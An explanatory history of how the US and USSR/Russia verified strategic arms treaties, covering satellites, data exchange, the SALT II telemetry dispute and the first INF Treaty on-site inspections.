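# On-site inspection and data exchange in US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms treaties

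## What treaty verification has to do, and the tools it uses

Between 1972 and 2026, the United States and the Soviet Union (Russia after 1991) limited their long-range nuclear forces by treaty. The treaties covered three kinds of weapon: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), launched from underground silos or mobile launchers; submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), launched from tubes in a submarine's hull; and heavy bombers, which carry bombs and cruise missiles across oceans. Negotiators call these "delivery vehicles" because they deliver nuclear warheads, which the later treaties also limited.

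A limit on secret weapons is of little use unless each side can check that the other is complying. At first the United States and the Soviet Union checked from a distance, chiefly with satellites. From 1988 they also sent inspectors to each other's missile bases and factories. The inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last nuclear arms treaty between the two countries (Masters and Baumgartner, *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, Council on Foreign Relations timeline).

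The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, gives these dates and central limits:

| Treaty | Signature | Central limit | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | ICBM silos and submarine tubes: 1,764 American, 2,568 Soviet | 1972–1977 |
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | 2,250 delivery vehicles each | Never |
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988–2019 |
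| START I | 31 July 1991 | 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads each | 1994–2009 |
| Moscow Treaty | 24 May 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each | 2003–2011 |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 700 deployed delivery vehicles and 1,550 deployed warheads each | 2011–2026 |

SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, START for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and INF for Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces. The INF Treaty covered missiles that are not usually considered strategic, but it belongs in this history because it brought the first inspections on American and Soviet soil, and START I copied its methods.

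The limits depended on what each side could see. SALT capped launchers rather than warheads because a satellite can find a silo but cannot see inside the nose of the missile it holds. Counting warheads required on-site inspectors, whom Moscow refused to accept, according to *The Verification Issue*, a Reagan-era paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

### Five parts of a verification regime

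Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring is the collection of data about the other side's forces, for example by cameras and inspectors. Governments then carry out verification, which the Congressional Research Service (1982), the research arm of the US Congress, defined as the process of assessing those data and deciding what they mean and what to do about them.

In 2011 the same body divided the whole business into five components, in the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

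It put treaty language first, because nobody can look for a violation without knowing what counts as one. The text defines the weapons it limits and can add rules solely to make checking easier, such as requiring all limited missiles to stay at declared places. Under that rule, a missile spotted in a forest is itself evidence of a violation, whereas otherwise an analyst would still have to work out whether the total was too high. The Moscow Treaty had no agreed definition of the warheads it limited, so neither side could check the other's count.

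The next step is monitoring, from outside the other country and, since the INF Treaty, also from inside it. Analysts then sort the data, discard what is unreliable and compare sources. More data does not always help, since a new report may contradict earlier ones. Some uncertainty always remains after this stage.

In the evaluation step, political leaders decide whether the other side has complied. The Congressional Research Service calls this step essentially political. The treaty's wording may be unclear and the analysts' information will be incomplete, so leaders have to judge whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and, if it is, whether it matters.

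The last step is resolution, in which a government that believes it has found a violation can raise the matter privately, build up its own forces to cancel the advantage, or leave the treaty. Many American critics in the 1970s and 1980s thought the regime would fail at this step because the United States lacked the will or the weapons to respond to Soviet cheating even when it detected it. If they were right, better monitoring could not have saved the treaties.

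### The tools

*National technical means* are a state's own remote collection systems, such as satellites, radars and signals interception, which work without entering the other state's territory. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), written for a mock Senate hearing, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman put the best resolution of American photographic satellites at six inches to a foot from a hundred miles up. That was enough to spot new silos and count submarines in the shipyards where they were built.

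None of the treaties of the 1970s defined "national technical means", as the physicist Allan Krass pointed out in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of his 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Americans did not want to discuss their more sensitive systems with the Soviets, and they feared that any system missing from a list would lose the treaty's protection. Under that protection, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or hide things from them.

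*Data exchange* is the set of declarations each side gives the other about the weapons the treaty limits. Under New START, these covered numbers, locations and technical characteristics. Once both sides accept the declarations as the starting point for counting, they become an *agreed data base*, which in the INF Treaty and START I took the form of a memorandum of understanding. Ifft, a longtime American arms control official, explains that without an agreed baseline, it could be very difficult to establish how many of anything there were later.

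A *notification* is a formal message that reports a change or an event and so keeps the data base current. Under START I, the State Department's *Notification Protocol* gave each side five days to report a change in its data if no other rule already covered it. Under New START, the two countries had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications by some point in 2012, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. They exchanged them through two offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

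Each ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber under New START also had a *unique identifier*, a serial number that tied it to one entry in the data base. The State Department (2010) explained that inspectors could confirm these numbers during their visits. An inspector could therefore check the declaration for a particular missile by reading its number, and it would be hard to explain a number that belonged to a missile declared to be somewhere else.

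The data base also separates *deployed* missiles, which are in or on their launchers, from *non-deployed* ones in storage, repair, transport or testing. The difference matters because a side with many spares could quickly load them into launchers. New START did not cap non-deployed missiles, but the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that they had to stay at specified facilities away from deployment sites.

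An *on-site inspection* is a visit by the other side's inspectors under rules on notice, access, equipment and time. The country being inspected is the *host*, and its *escorts* are the officials who accompany the inspectors throughout. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and both countries used their full quota in 2011.

At missile bases, inspectors mainly counted *reentry vehicles*, the shells that carry warheads back down through the atmosphere, as a stand-in for the warheads themselves. START I had assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile. The Department of Defense explains that New START instead counted the actual number on each missile.

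In *portal monitoring*, resident inspectors continuously watch the gates and perimeter of a missile plant without entering it. American inspectors did this at Votkinsk, where Russia built its mobile missiles. New START dropped portal monitoring. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could observe it.

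*Telemetry* is the stream of measurements that a missile transmits during a flight test. The other side can use it to work out the missile's weight, thrust and warhead releases. Under START I, the parties agreed not to encrypt telemetry and to hand over tapes of it. New START provided for the exchange of telemetry from up to five launches a year.

The two parties took questions about verification to an *implementation commission*, a standing joint body whose discussions were confidential. Under New START, this was the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was to meet at least twice a year.

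These tools compensate for one another's weaknesses. A declaration is easy to falsify, but it is specific enough for an inspector to check. Inspectors see only the places the treaty opens to them, and an undeclared missile would presumably be somewhere else, where satellites can look for it. Even after 1987, the two governments got most of their information from national technical means and used the cooperative measures to confirm it and fill in detail.

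### What a treaty needs and what intelligence wants

Both countries would have monitored each other's missiles even without a treaty. The Congressional Research Service therefore distinguishes the information needed for verification from the much broader information that intelligence services want. Verification requires only enough information about a missile to determine whether it breaks a treaty rule.

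Telemetry shows how hard it is to separate treaty verification from intelligence gathering. SALT II limited a missile's throw-weight, roughly the useful load it can lift, but not its accuracy. SIPRI's Krass pointed out that the data needed to measure throw-weight also help in estimating accuracy. The Soviet Union held that monitoring should collect only what the treaty required. This is reasonable in principle, but impossible in practice when the same data serve both purposes.

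The distinction mattered in 1979, when the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that had followed Soviet missile tests. Senate critics of SALT II considered the loss close to fatal. According to the New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown replied that recovering the full intelligence capacity would take until 1983 or 1984, but recovering enough of it to verify SALT II adequately would take about a year. He reasoned that each new Soviet ICBM needed around 20 test flights over several years, so the United States could miss some flights and still judge the missile from the whole series. The argument seems sound for a new missile with a long test programme, but weaker for a small change that needs only a flight or two.

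### Detection, deterrence and confidence

According to the Congressional Research Service, a verification regime has three objectives: to detect violations that threaten a country's security while there is still time to act, to deter such violations, and to build confidence in the treaty.

In the Mershon Center paper, Milburn and Watman used a simple calculation to show how hard it would be to hide a new weapon. A secret weapon has to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States had a fair to excellent chance of noticing every stage but research. It needed to detect the programme at only one stage. If the chance of detection were only one half at each of the four later stages, the probability of missing the whole programme would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. Milburn and Watman thought the real odds of detection were much better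 than one half. The calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, which they may not be, since a state that has learned to hide a factory has probably learned something about hiding what it produces.

Deterring a violation may take a lower chance of detection than the monitoring side would want. In SIPRI's 1985 book *Verification*, Krass wrote that the monitoring side might demand a 90 percent chance of catching a secret nuclear test, while a 30 percent chance might be enough to dissuade the side thinking of cheating. He saw no objective way to choose between the figures, because the answer depends on how hostile the two sides are and on what each expects to happen after a discovery. Monitoring also deters cheating because hiding facilities costs money, and a military that has to keep its missiles out of sight may trust them less.

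Confidence is the hardest of the three to measure, but the Congressional Research Service considers it particularly valuable in the case of START I, under which officials of both countries spent 15 years working through questions about the forces central to their security.

### "Adequate" and "effective"

No treaty can be verified perfectly, so governments have to decide how much verification is enough. In the 1970s the United States required "adequate" verification, meaning that it could detect any militarily significant cheating in time to respond and offset it. Officials graded their confidence from High down to Very Low.

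Brown made the best-known case for this standard in his testimony on SALT II. He argued that any cheating large enough to matter would be detected, and that smaller violations would hardly be worth the political risk. The argument depends on the size of the arsenals, because a few dozen extra warheads change little when each side already has thousands.

Some critics disputed the premise that small violations were harmless. One senator asked Brown how his wife would feel if he came home and told her he had been "adequately faithful". Krass, drawing on an earlier analysis, divided American attitudes into schools. The substantive school cared about violations that shifted the military balance. The legalistic school cared about all violations, since a partner that breaks small rules may be testing whether anyone will object. A third school, labelled metaphysical, took the absence of evidence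 as a sign that violations were well hidden. Krass dismissed this last school, and he was right that no monitoring system can satisfy it, because it demands proof that nothing is hidden anywhere.

The Reagan administration moved the official standard toward the stricter schools and renamed it "effective" verification. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even when it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it appeared to tolerate this. The new standard therefore also covered lesser violations that might call for a political response. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, added that the provisions should make ambiguous situations less likely.

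Yet when the administration had to defend its own treaty, its test sounded much like the old one. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated and advised on arms control under Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets could not deploy a "militarily meaningful" force without Washington seeing some sign of it. Brown could have said the same of SALT II. Nitze could hardly have promised more, since a single overlooked missile would disprove a claim that the United States would catch every minor breach.

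The change of word mattered more in negotiation. In practice, "effective" verification meant emphasizing on-site inspection, and some Reagan officials treated Soviet willingness to accept cooperative measures as a test of good faith. In 1985, Krass thought that demands presented in this way were bound to fail, but two years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that let American inspectors onto its missile bases.

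## 1969 to 1979: SALT, satellites and the first agreed numbers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in late 1969, nearly two decades before American inspectors entered a Soviet missile base. The Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. Satellites of the time could monitor launchers because a silo takes months to dig and stays in place, and a missile submarine has to leave its building hall before it can go to sea.

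A freeze is also easy to monitor. American analysts could look for new silos without needing the Soviet Union to agree on how many it already had.

The freeze was weak because it did not limit warheads. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the talks began a year later than planned, and during that year the United States successfully tested MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. The Soviet Union was five years behind. The negotiators did not limit MIRVs, and the number of warheads kept growing while the number of launchers stayed the same.

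Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the SALT II talks, thought this made launchers the wrong thing to limit. "Launchers don't kill," he said in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He was right about the military danger, but satellites could not count warheads directly. SALT II partly made up for this by classifying missiles by type. Once a side had tested a missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it carried.

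The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, notes that neither agreement provided for inspections. Moscow still refused them, and the two sides could verify a limit on silos and submarine tubes without them.

### Promises not to interfere or conceal

SALT II repeated the 1972 pledges not to interfere with national technical means or hide weapons from them. Article XV worded the second pledge as a ban on "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification, according to the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

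The pledge covered only deliberate concealment. It did not require either side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. But the negotiators ruled out shelters over missile silos if these impeded verification. They also extended the pledge to flight tests, where a side might try to hide which missile went with which launcher.

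These promises worked best for large, fixed objects, and mobile missiles were harder to verify. A White House meeting record released by the CIA shows officials worrying that the SS-20, a Soviet intermediate-range missile on a mobile launcher, would make it difficult to verify a ban on deploying mobile ICBMs. They proposed to ban production as well, which the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, thought his agency could verify with reasonable confidence. They also wanted the Soviets to suggest verification arrangements. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator, warned that his counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, would not discuss the subject without instructions.

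### Soviet secrecy at the negotiating table

Semenov may not have had much to say. *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994) contains the transcript of a May 1994 meeting where former officials from both countries went over the history of the talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington throughout SALT, recalled that his side never volunteered a figure for its own nuclear weapons, but waited for the Americans to offer one and then accepted, rejected or adjusted it.

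The names used for Soviet weapons were American too. Dobrynin wrote "Backfire", the Western name for a Soviet bomber, in his telegrams to Moscow because he did not know what the Soviet air force called it. He once asked Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko to let the diplomats visit a factory or an airfield so that they would at least know what they were negotiating about, but was told that it was top secret.

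In a better-known story, told in The Washington Monthly's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, Semenov became confused at a formal session about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile, and Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on the Soviet delegation, interrupted to correct him. Ogarkov then asked a senior American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, because such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues." The story is second-hand, but it fits Dobrynin's account of his own experience.

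Dobrynin's account is somewhat exaggerated. He admitted overstating how simple Soviet diplomacy had been, and he praised the team in Geneva, where diplomats, officers and KGB men worked closely together. Soviet officials did propose numbers for the limits. Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general at the same conference, described a decision in Moscow to offer a cut in the overall ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250. Soviet officials at first withheld the number of weapons they already had, but they had disclosed it by the end of SALT II.

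### The data base of 1979

SALT II set equal ceilings. To bring both sides down to 2,250 delivery vehicles, the negotiators had to establish how many each side had and which weapons counted toward the total. This made the old arrangement awkward, because Soviet negotiators who only reacted to American figures could later disown them.

The negotiators dealt with this in two steps. First they wrote a joint memorandum, also reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, in which both sides agreed on the numbers as of 1 November 1978. Then, at the signing in Vienna on 18 June 1979, each side declared its own numbers as of that day. Ralph Earle, by then the head of the American delegation, handed the American statement to his Soviet counterpart, Karpov, who signed a matching one.

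| Category | US, Nov. 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov. 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Fixed ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| Launchers of MIRVed SLBMs | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
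| Heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with ranges over 600 km | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy bombers equipped only for air-to-surface ballistic missiles (ASBMs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASBMs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MIRVed ASBMs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some rows are subsets of others, so the totals here count only ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers. In June 1979 the United States had 2,283 of these delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union had 2,504. To reach the final ceiling of 2,250, the United States would have had to remove 33 and the Soviet Union 254.

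In the seven and a half months between the two dates, the Soviet Union gained 32 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs while its total of ICBM launchers stayed the same, which suggests that it was putting MIRVed missiles into existing silos.

The United States already had its own estimates and could check the Soviet figures only by satellite, so I think what it gained was a Soviet signature on them.

An American estimate did not commit the Soviet government to any number. If American analysts had counted 1,410 silos in 1982 and there had been no agreed figure, the Soviet Union could have replied that the Americans had miscounted from the start. Once it had signed a figure of 1,398, it would have had to explain the additional twelve.

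Agreeing on numbers also exposed differences of definition, because the two sides could not count heavy bombers without deciding what qualified as one. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers and promised to alter them visibly so that they could not be mistaken for bombers. The negotiators left out the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, in its existing form. They also left out the Backfire, after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave President Jimmy Carter a written statement on its production and confirmed that the rate would not exceed 30 a year.

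The two sides also had to agree on how to count missile launchers. The United States did not have to count 177 partly dismantled launchers for its old Atlas and Titan I missiles. The Soviet Union agreed to count every ICBM launcher around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk as MIRVed. The treaty also included a short glossary, which recorded that the Soviet Tupolev-95 was the aircraft Americans called the Bear.

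For aircraft, the negotiators relied on *functionally related observable differences*, which are visible features, checkable by national technical means, that show whether an aircraft can perform a given mission. To distinguish existing heavy bombers without long-range cruise missiles from those equipped to carry them, the treaty accepted *externally observable differences*, which only had to make the two versions distinguishable from outside.

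The data base was thin by later standards. It gave only totals, without locations or serial numbers, and left out missiles in storage. The two sides were to update it at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled compliance questions.

### The telemetry clause

Counting launchers was not enough to verify SALT II's limits on missile types. The treaty allowed each side only one new type of light ICBM and used launch-weight and throw-weight to distinguish light missiles from heavy ones. American analysts worked out such characteristics partly from telemetry, which the Soviet Union had begun to encrypt.

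Turner wanted a ban on encrypting telemetry. A press report in CIA files said he had warned the White House that without one he would feel obliged to tell the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify. The Soviets rejected even a milder proposal when Secretary of State Cyrus Vance visited Moscow in October 1978, maintaining that telemetry had nothing to do with verification.

By December the argument had narrowed to wording. On the 22nd, Vance reported in his *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) that Gromyko seemed ready to ban withholding telemetry when this impeded verification, and had said the Standing Consultative Commission could consider any disputes. But Gromyko had not expressly conceded that withholding telemetry *could* impede verification, and Vance intended to get him to do so.

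According to the *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), Vance told Gromyko the next day that the Soviet practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording, and Gromyko "did not contradict" him. Carter wrote on the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

The final clause left each side free to transmit telemetry in any form, including encrypted, except when "such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty." In practice, the side testing the missile was the first to judge whether encryption would impede verification, because it decided before the flight what to encrypt. The other side could object afterwards, but to make a convincing case it would have to explain which measurements it needed and could no longer read. If the United States did this, it would tell the Soviets a good deal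 about American listening posts.

Rowny called the arrangement a "Catch 22". By his account, the Soviets promised not to encrypt information relevant to the treaty's provisions, then refused to include in those provisions the things the Americans wanted to measure. The clause gave the two sides no way to agree on which encryption would be a violation, but it did establish that some would be, so his description of it as meaningless goes a little far.

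The Soviet negotiators had their own reasons for distrust. Dobrynin recalled that the Americans cited the need for Senate approval to justify so many requests that the Soviet government held a special discussion of the matter in the autumn of 1978. One request, which Moscow refused, concerned American reconnaissance flights along the Soviet–Turkish border. Vance replied that verification really was a central political issue in Washington and mentioned the loss of the monitoring site in Iran. Both accounts were probably accurate, since the Senate's doubts were real and also useful to American negotiators.

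### Signed, observed and abandoned

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979, four days after he and Brezhnev signed it. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. The United States never ratified SALT II. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and later Ronald Reagan nevertheless agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement.

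This political commitment lasted until May 1986, some months after the treaty would have expired. Reagan then announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure" (quoted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). His list of Soviet violations included encrypted telemetry and a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25. Moscow maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted modernization of an older missile. Settling that question required measurements from its flight tests, data the two governments had failed to agree on in 1978.

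## 1986 to 2001: the INF Treaty and the first inspections on Soviet and American soil

In September 1986, four months after Reagan gave up the SALT limits, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign officers inspect military exercises. The United States had been proposing on-site inspection for more than 30 years, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American inspection agency. Until then the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspection only for Antarctica and outer space, which belonged to neither country.

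The new agreement, the Stockholm Document, bound 35 states and covered conventional forces. A state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving more than 17,000 troops. The other alliance could send a four-person team to inspect, and the host could not refuse. Each state could make only one such inspection a year, and the 35 states made only five in total in 1987. The Soviet Union had conceded very little access, but it could no longer object to inspection in principle. Its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later called the agreement a historical threshold.

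### The Soviet reversal and the American retreat

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also accepted intrusive inspection in principle for intermediate-range missiles, but he would sign a missile treaty only as part of a package that restricted Reagan's planned missile defences. The Soviet leadership dropped that condition on 26 February 1987. Records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, show that Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued the day before that only a major new initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office.

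In March the Americans proposed very demanding checks, which the Los Angeles Times described in *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. Each side would station about 200 people at six to 14 of the other's missile facilities. Inspectors could also visit any suspect site at short notice, and the host would have no right to refuse. An American official admitted that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, but said that the United States would then ask to see the KGB's. Few officials in Washington expected the Soviet Union to accept the whole package.

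The Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting the idea of inspection at any time and place. When Secretary of State George Shultz raised verification in Moscow on 14 April, Gorbachev offered a regime that went further than the United States was prepared to go, according to the National Security Archive.

American agencies now had to consider hosting Soviet inspectors. Time magazine reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies objected to the proposal, and a Pentagon official said that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall." In late August American negotiators eased their demands and asked for challenge inspections at only a few facilities. Conservatives were furious, and an arms control expert at the Heritage Foundation complained that the new arrangements did not guarantee that the Soviets would not cheat.

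The administration replied that Gorbachev had since agreed to scrap these missiles worldwide, so there would be no factories or operating bases left to inspect. This argument had some merit. The March draft would have let each side keep 100 warheads, so inspectors would have had to tell permitted missiles from extra ones. Under a complete ban, any missile they found would be a violation. But a ban does not help inspectors find missiles at undeclared sites, which was the purpose of challenge inspections. Objections from the FBI and CIA probably mattered more than the administration's argument. Some hard-liners had backed the strict terms because they expected the Soviets to reject them and the treaty to fail, and they had given little thought to what would happen if the Soviets agreed.

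### The memorandum of understanding

The final treaty let inspectors visit only places that the two sides had listed in the memorandum of understanding. While the SALT II data base had consisted of ten rows of totals, the INF treaty's data appendix ran to 126 pages, according to The Moscow Times (2012), with map coordinates and drawings of the sites.

In the treaty text on the State Department's archived website, the entry for the SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in Soviet Byelorussia, gives the base's position to the second of latitude and longitude and lists six missiles, six launchers, six launch canisters and six launcher shelters. A diagram marked the boundary of each base. An inspector who counted seven missiles at Rechitsa would have found a discrepancy without knowing anything about the rest of the Soviet arsenal.

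The memorandum also recorded the dimensions and weight of each type of missile. Inspectors could look inside a building, vehicle or crate only if it was large enough to hold a listed item, so overstating an item's size could have kept them from searching some hiding places. Each side therefore sent a team to measure the other's weapons. At six Soviet sites, Commander John Williams of the US Navy and his team picked a missile and launcher of each type at random to measure.

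Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American inspection agency, recalled an argument over the SS-20 in *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave while the inspections were under way. The Soviets at first said that the missile became so unstable outside its climate-controlled canister that they never removed it. Eventually they took one out and separated its two stages, and the Americans measured and weighed the stages with their own equipment.

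The first data described the forces as of 1 November 1987. Each side updated them when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and every six months afterwards. Between updates, each side had to give 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles and report the result within 48 hours. It also had to report each missile's journey within 48 hours of arrival, giving the missile's location at least once for every four days in transit.

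In the June 1988 update, the United States declared 2,332 items, including 846 missiles, and the Soviet Union declared 5,439, including 1,846 missiles. The rest were launchers, canisters, special vehicles and other equipment.

### Five kinds of inspection

| Type | Purpose | Timing | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Confirm the declared numbers | 1 July to 29 August 1988 | None; every inspectable site |
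| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and equipment | July 1988 to May 1991 | None; every scheduled elimination |
| Closeout | Confirm that a site no longer had an INF role | Within 60 days of its scheduled closure | None; one visit per closed site |
| Short-notice | Recheck current and former sites | From 90 days after the treaty took effect until 2001 | 20 a year for three years, 15 for the next five, 10 for the last five |
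| Portal monitoring | Watch what left one missile plant in each country | From July 1988, for up to 13 years | Continuous; up to 30 resident inspectors |

The fifth type put American inspectors at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah.

In elimination inspections, inspectors watched the host country destroy its missiles after it had removed the warheads and guidance systems. The Soviets blew up most of their SS-20s at the Kapustin Yar test range. The Americans burned the fuel out of their Pershing missiles, crushed the casings, and sawed their cruise missiles in half. Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them during the first six months. The treaty required each side to destroy its shorter-range missiles within 18 months and the rest within three years.

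The treaty had no provisions for counting or dismantling warheads, as Richter points out in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Inspectors could certify that a missile had been eliminated, but the country that owned it kept the nuclear explosive.

To close a site, the host had to remove the missiles and equipment, demolish the special structures and stop all related work. *INF Closeout Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, explains that a single visit could serve as both baseline and closeout inspection if the site was already empty when the treaty took effect. One such site was a factory in Sverdlovsk that had made launchers for a Soviet cruise missile. The Soviet Union had listed the factory but recorded no items there, which implied that production had ended. On 17 July 1988 a ten-person American team went there to check.

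The host could put a closed base to another military use, and Lajoie noted that an SS-20 base could become a base for the permitted SS-25. Each side could therefore return to check how a site was being used, with 185 short-notice inspections allowed over 13 years. If the Americans chose at random, 20 visits a year among about 130 Soviet sites gave each site roughly a 15 percent chance of a visit in any one year and about a 40 percent chance over three years. The chance was presumably higher for sites the Americans found suspicious.

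This would have deterred the Soviet Union from hiding missiles at a declared site, but not at an undeclared one. Lajoie said the treaty was not in any fashion "an anyplace, anytime" regime, so the United States still relied on satellites to monitor undeclared sites.

The treaty made it somewhat easier for satellites to monitor bases for longer-range mobile missiles such as the SS-25, which were outside the inspection system unless they had formerly been INF bases. The United States could make up to six requests a year, each naming one base. The Soviets then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles into the open on their launchers, where they had to stay until 12 hours after the request. This right lasted for at most three years, and the negotiators expected a strategic arms treaty to replace it.

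### The first inspection, at Rechitsa

The first American inspection began on 1 July 1988, when Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley and his team landed in Moscow. Moscow was one of two *points of entry*, the airports through which inspectors had to enter the Soviet Union. The Americans had to give at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival, but they did not have to say which site they would visit.

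Colonel Ivan Abrosimov, the head of the Soviet escorts, met the inspectors at the airport. They went through customs and then to their lodgings. After a compulsory wait of at least four hours, Kelley announced that he wanted to inspect Rechitsa. FAS reproduces this account from Harahan's history.

The Soviets now had nine hours to get the team there. Richter explains that within one hour of the site being named, the host also had to stop missiles, launchers and support equipment from leaving it. An SS-20 travelled on its own launch vehicle, so a commander hiding a violation might have used that hour to send one into the forest. After that, moving a missile off the site would have broken a second rule.

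The group flew to Byelorussia and went on by bus. The base commander briefed the inspectors for about an hour, using a diagram that showed the number and location of the missiles and equipment. The inspection started at 4:01 a.m. local time on 2 July.

The inspectors could examine the whole area inside the declared boundary and search any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. They could split into groups of at least two. They had brought measuring equipment and a camera, but under the treaty only the hosts could take photographs, at the inspectors' request. The camera produced instant prints in duplicate, one for each side.

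Kelley had up to 24 hours but declared the inspection finished after about eight. His team then wrote a report in English and Russian that gave the type of inspection, the site's name and the number of each item they had seen. Kelley and Abrosimov signed two copies, and the Americans returned to Moscow the same day.

If the two sides could not resolve an ambiguity during an inspection, they recorded it in the report and attached any photographs. They were not allowed to say whether it amounted to a violation, because that judgment was verification, which the treaty left to governments. The leader of the team at Sverdlovsk therefore told a Soviet reporter that he had no right to comment on the results.

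### Consent from the basing countries

Only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties to the treaty, but many of their missiles were in other countries. American missiles and their equipment were in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and Soviet ones were in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. An American promise to admit Soviet inspectors therefore did not give them the right to enter a base in Britain, for example.

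The United States therefore signed a separate agreement with its five allies on 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty. The allies agreed to admit Soviet inspectors but took on no obligations under the INF Treaty itself. Richter shows that the separate agreement required them to staff a contact point around the clock and approve an inspection team's flight plan within 90 minutes. Their own officials could accompany the inspectors alongside the American escorts, and Lajoie found that the five governments had slightly different ideas of what "full escort" meant. The treaty also limited visits to each ally, because neither side could use more than half of its yearly short-notice quota in any one basing country.

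The Soviet Union made its own agreements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia. On 21 July 1988 Kelley's team landed in Prague to inspect Hranice, a base in Moravia from which the Soviet Union had removed its SS-12 missiles in March. Abrosimov met them again, this time with officials from two Czechoslovak ministries. The Czechoslovak army had already taken over the barracks, so the Americans checked some of its vehicles as well as the buildings. They also checked a former combat position of the Soviet missile unit.

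Allied consent did not extend the treaty to the allies' own missiles. West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria all had shorter-range missiles of the banned types. Each country's missiles were destroyed by national decision between 1991 and 2002, and INF inspectors did not verify the destruction.

### What the inspections counted

During the 60 days of baseline inspections, American teams made 114 visits covering 129 Soviet sites, according to the chapter of Harahan's history posted on the FAS website. Soviet teams inspected all 31 American sites. Sixteen of the Soviet sites and five of the American ones were already empty, so these visits also served as their close-out inspections. Together the inspectors recorded 7,681 items, about 99 percent of the number the two governments had declared.

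The official sources differ on the number of Soviet sites. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives 133, while Harahan gives 130 and says that Americans inspected them all. The difference probably comes from three missile assembly plants, including Votkinsk, that the Soviet Union had listed but the treaty exempted from baseline inspection. That would not explain why Harahan's own breakdown by type of site adds up to only 129. Lajoie spoke of 133 "inspectable activities" at 117 locations, so the total also depended on whether one counted facilities in the same place separately.

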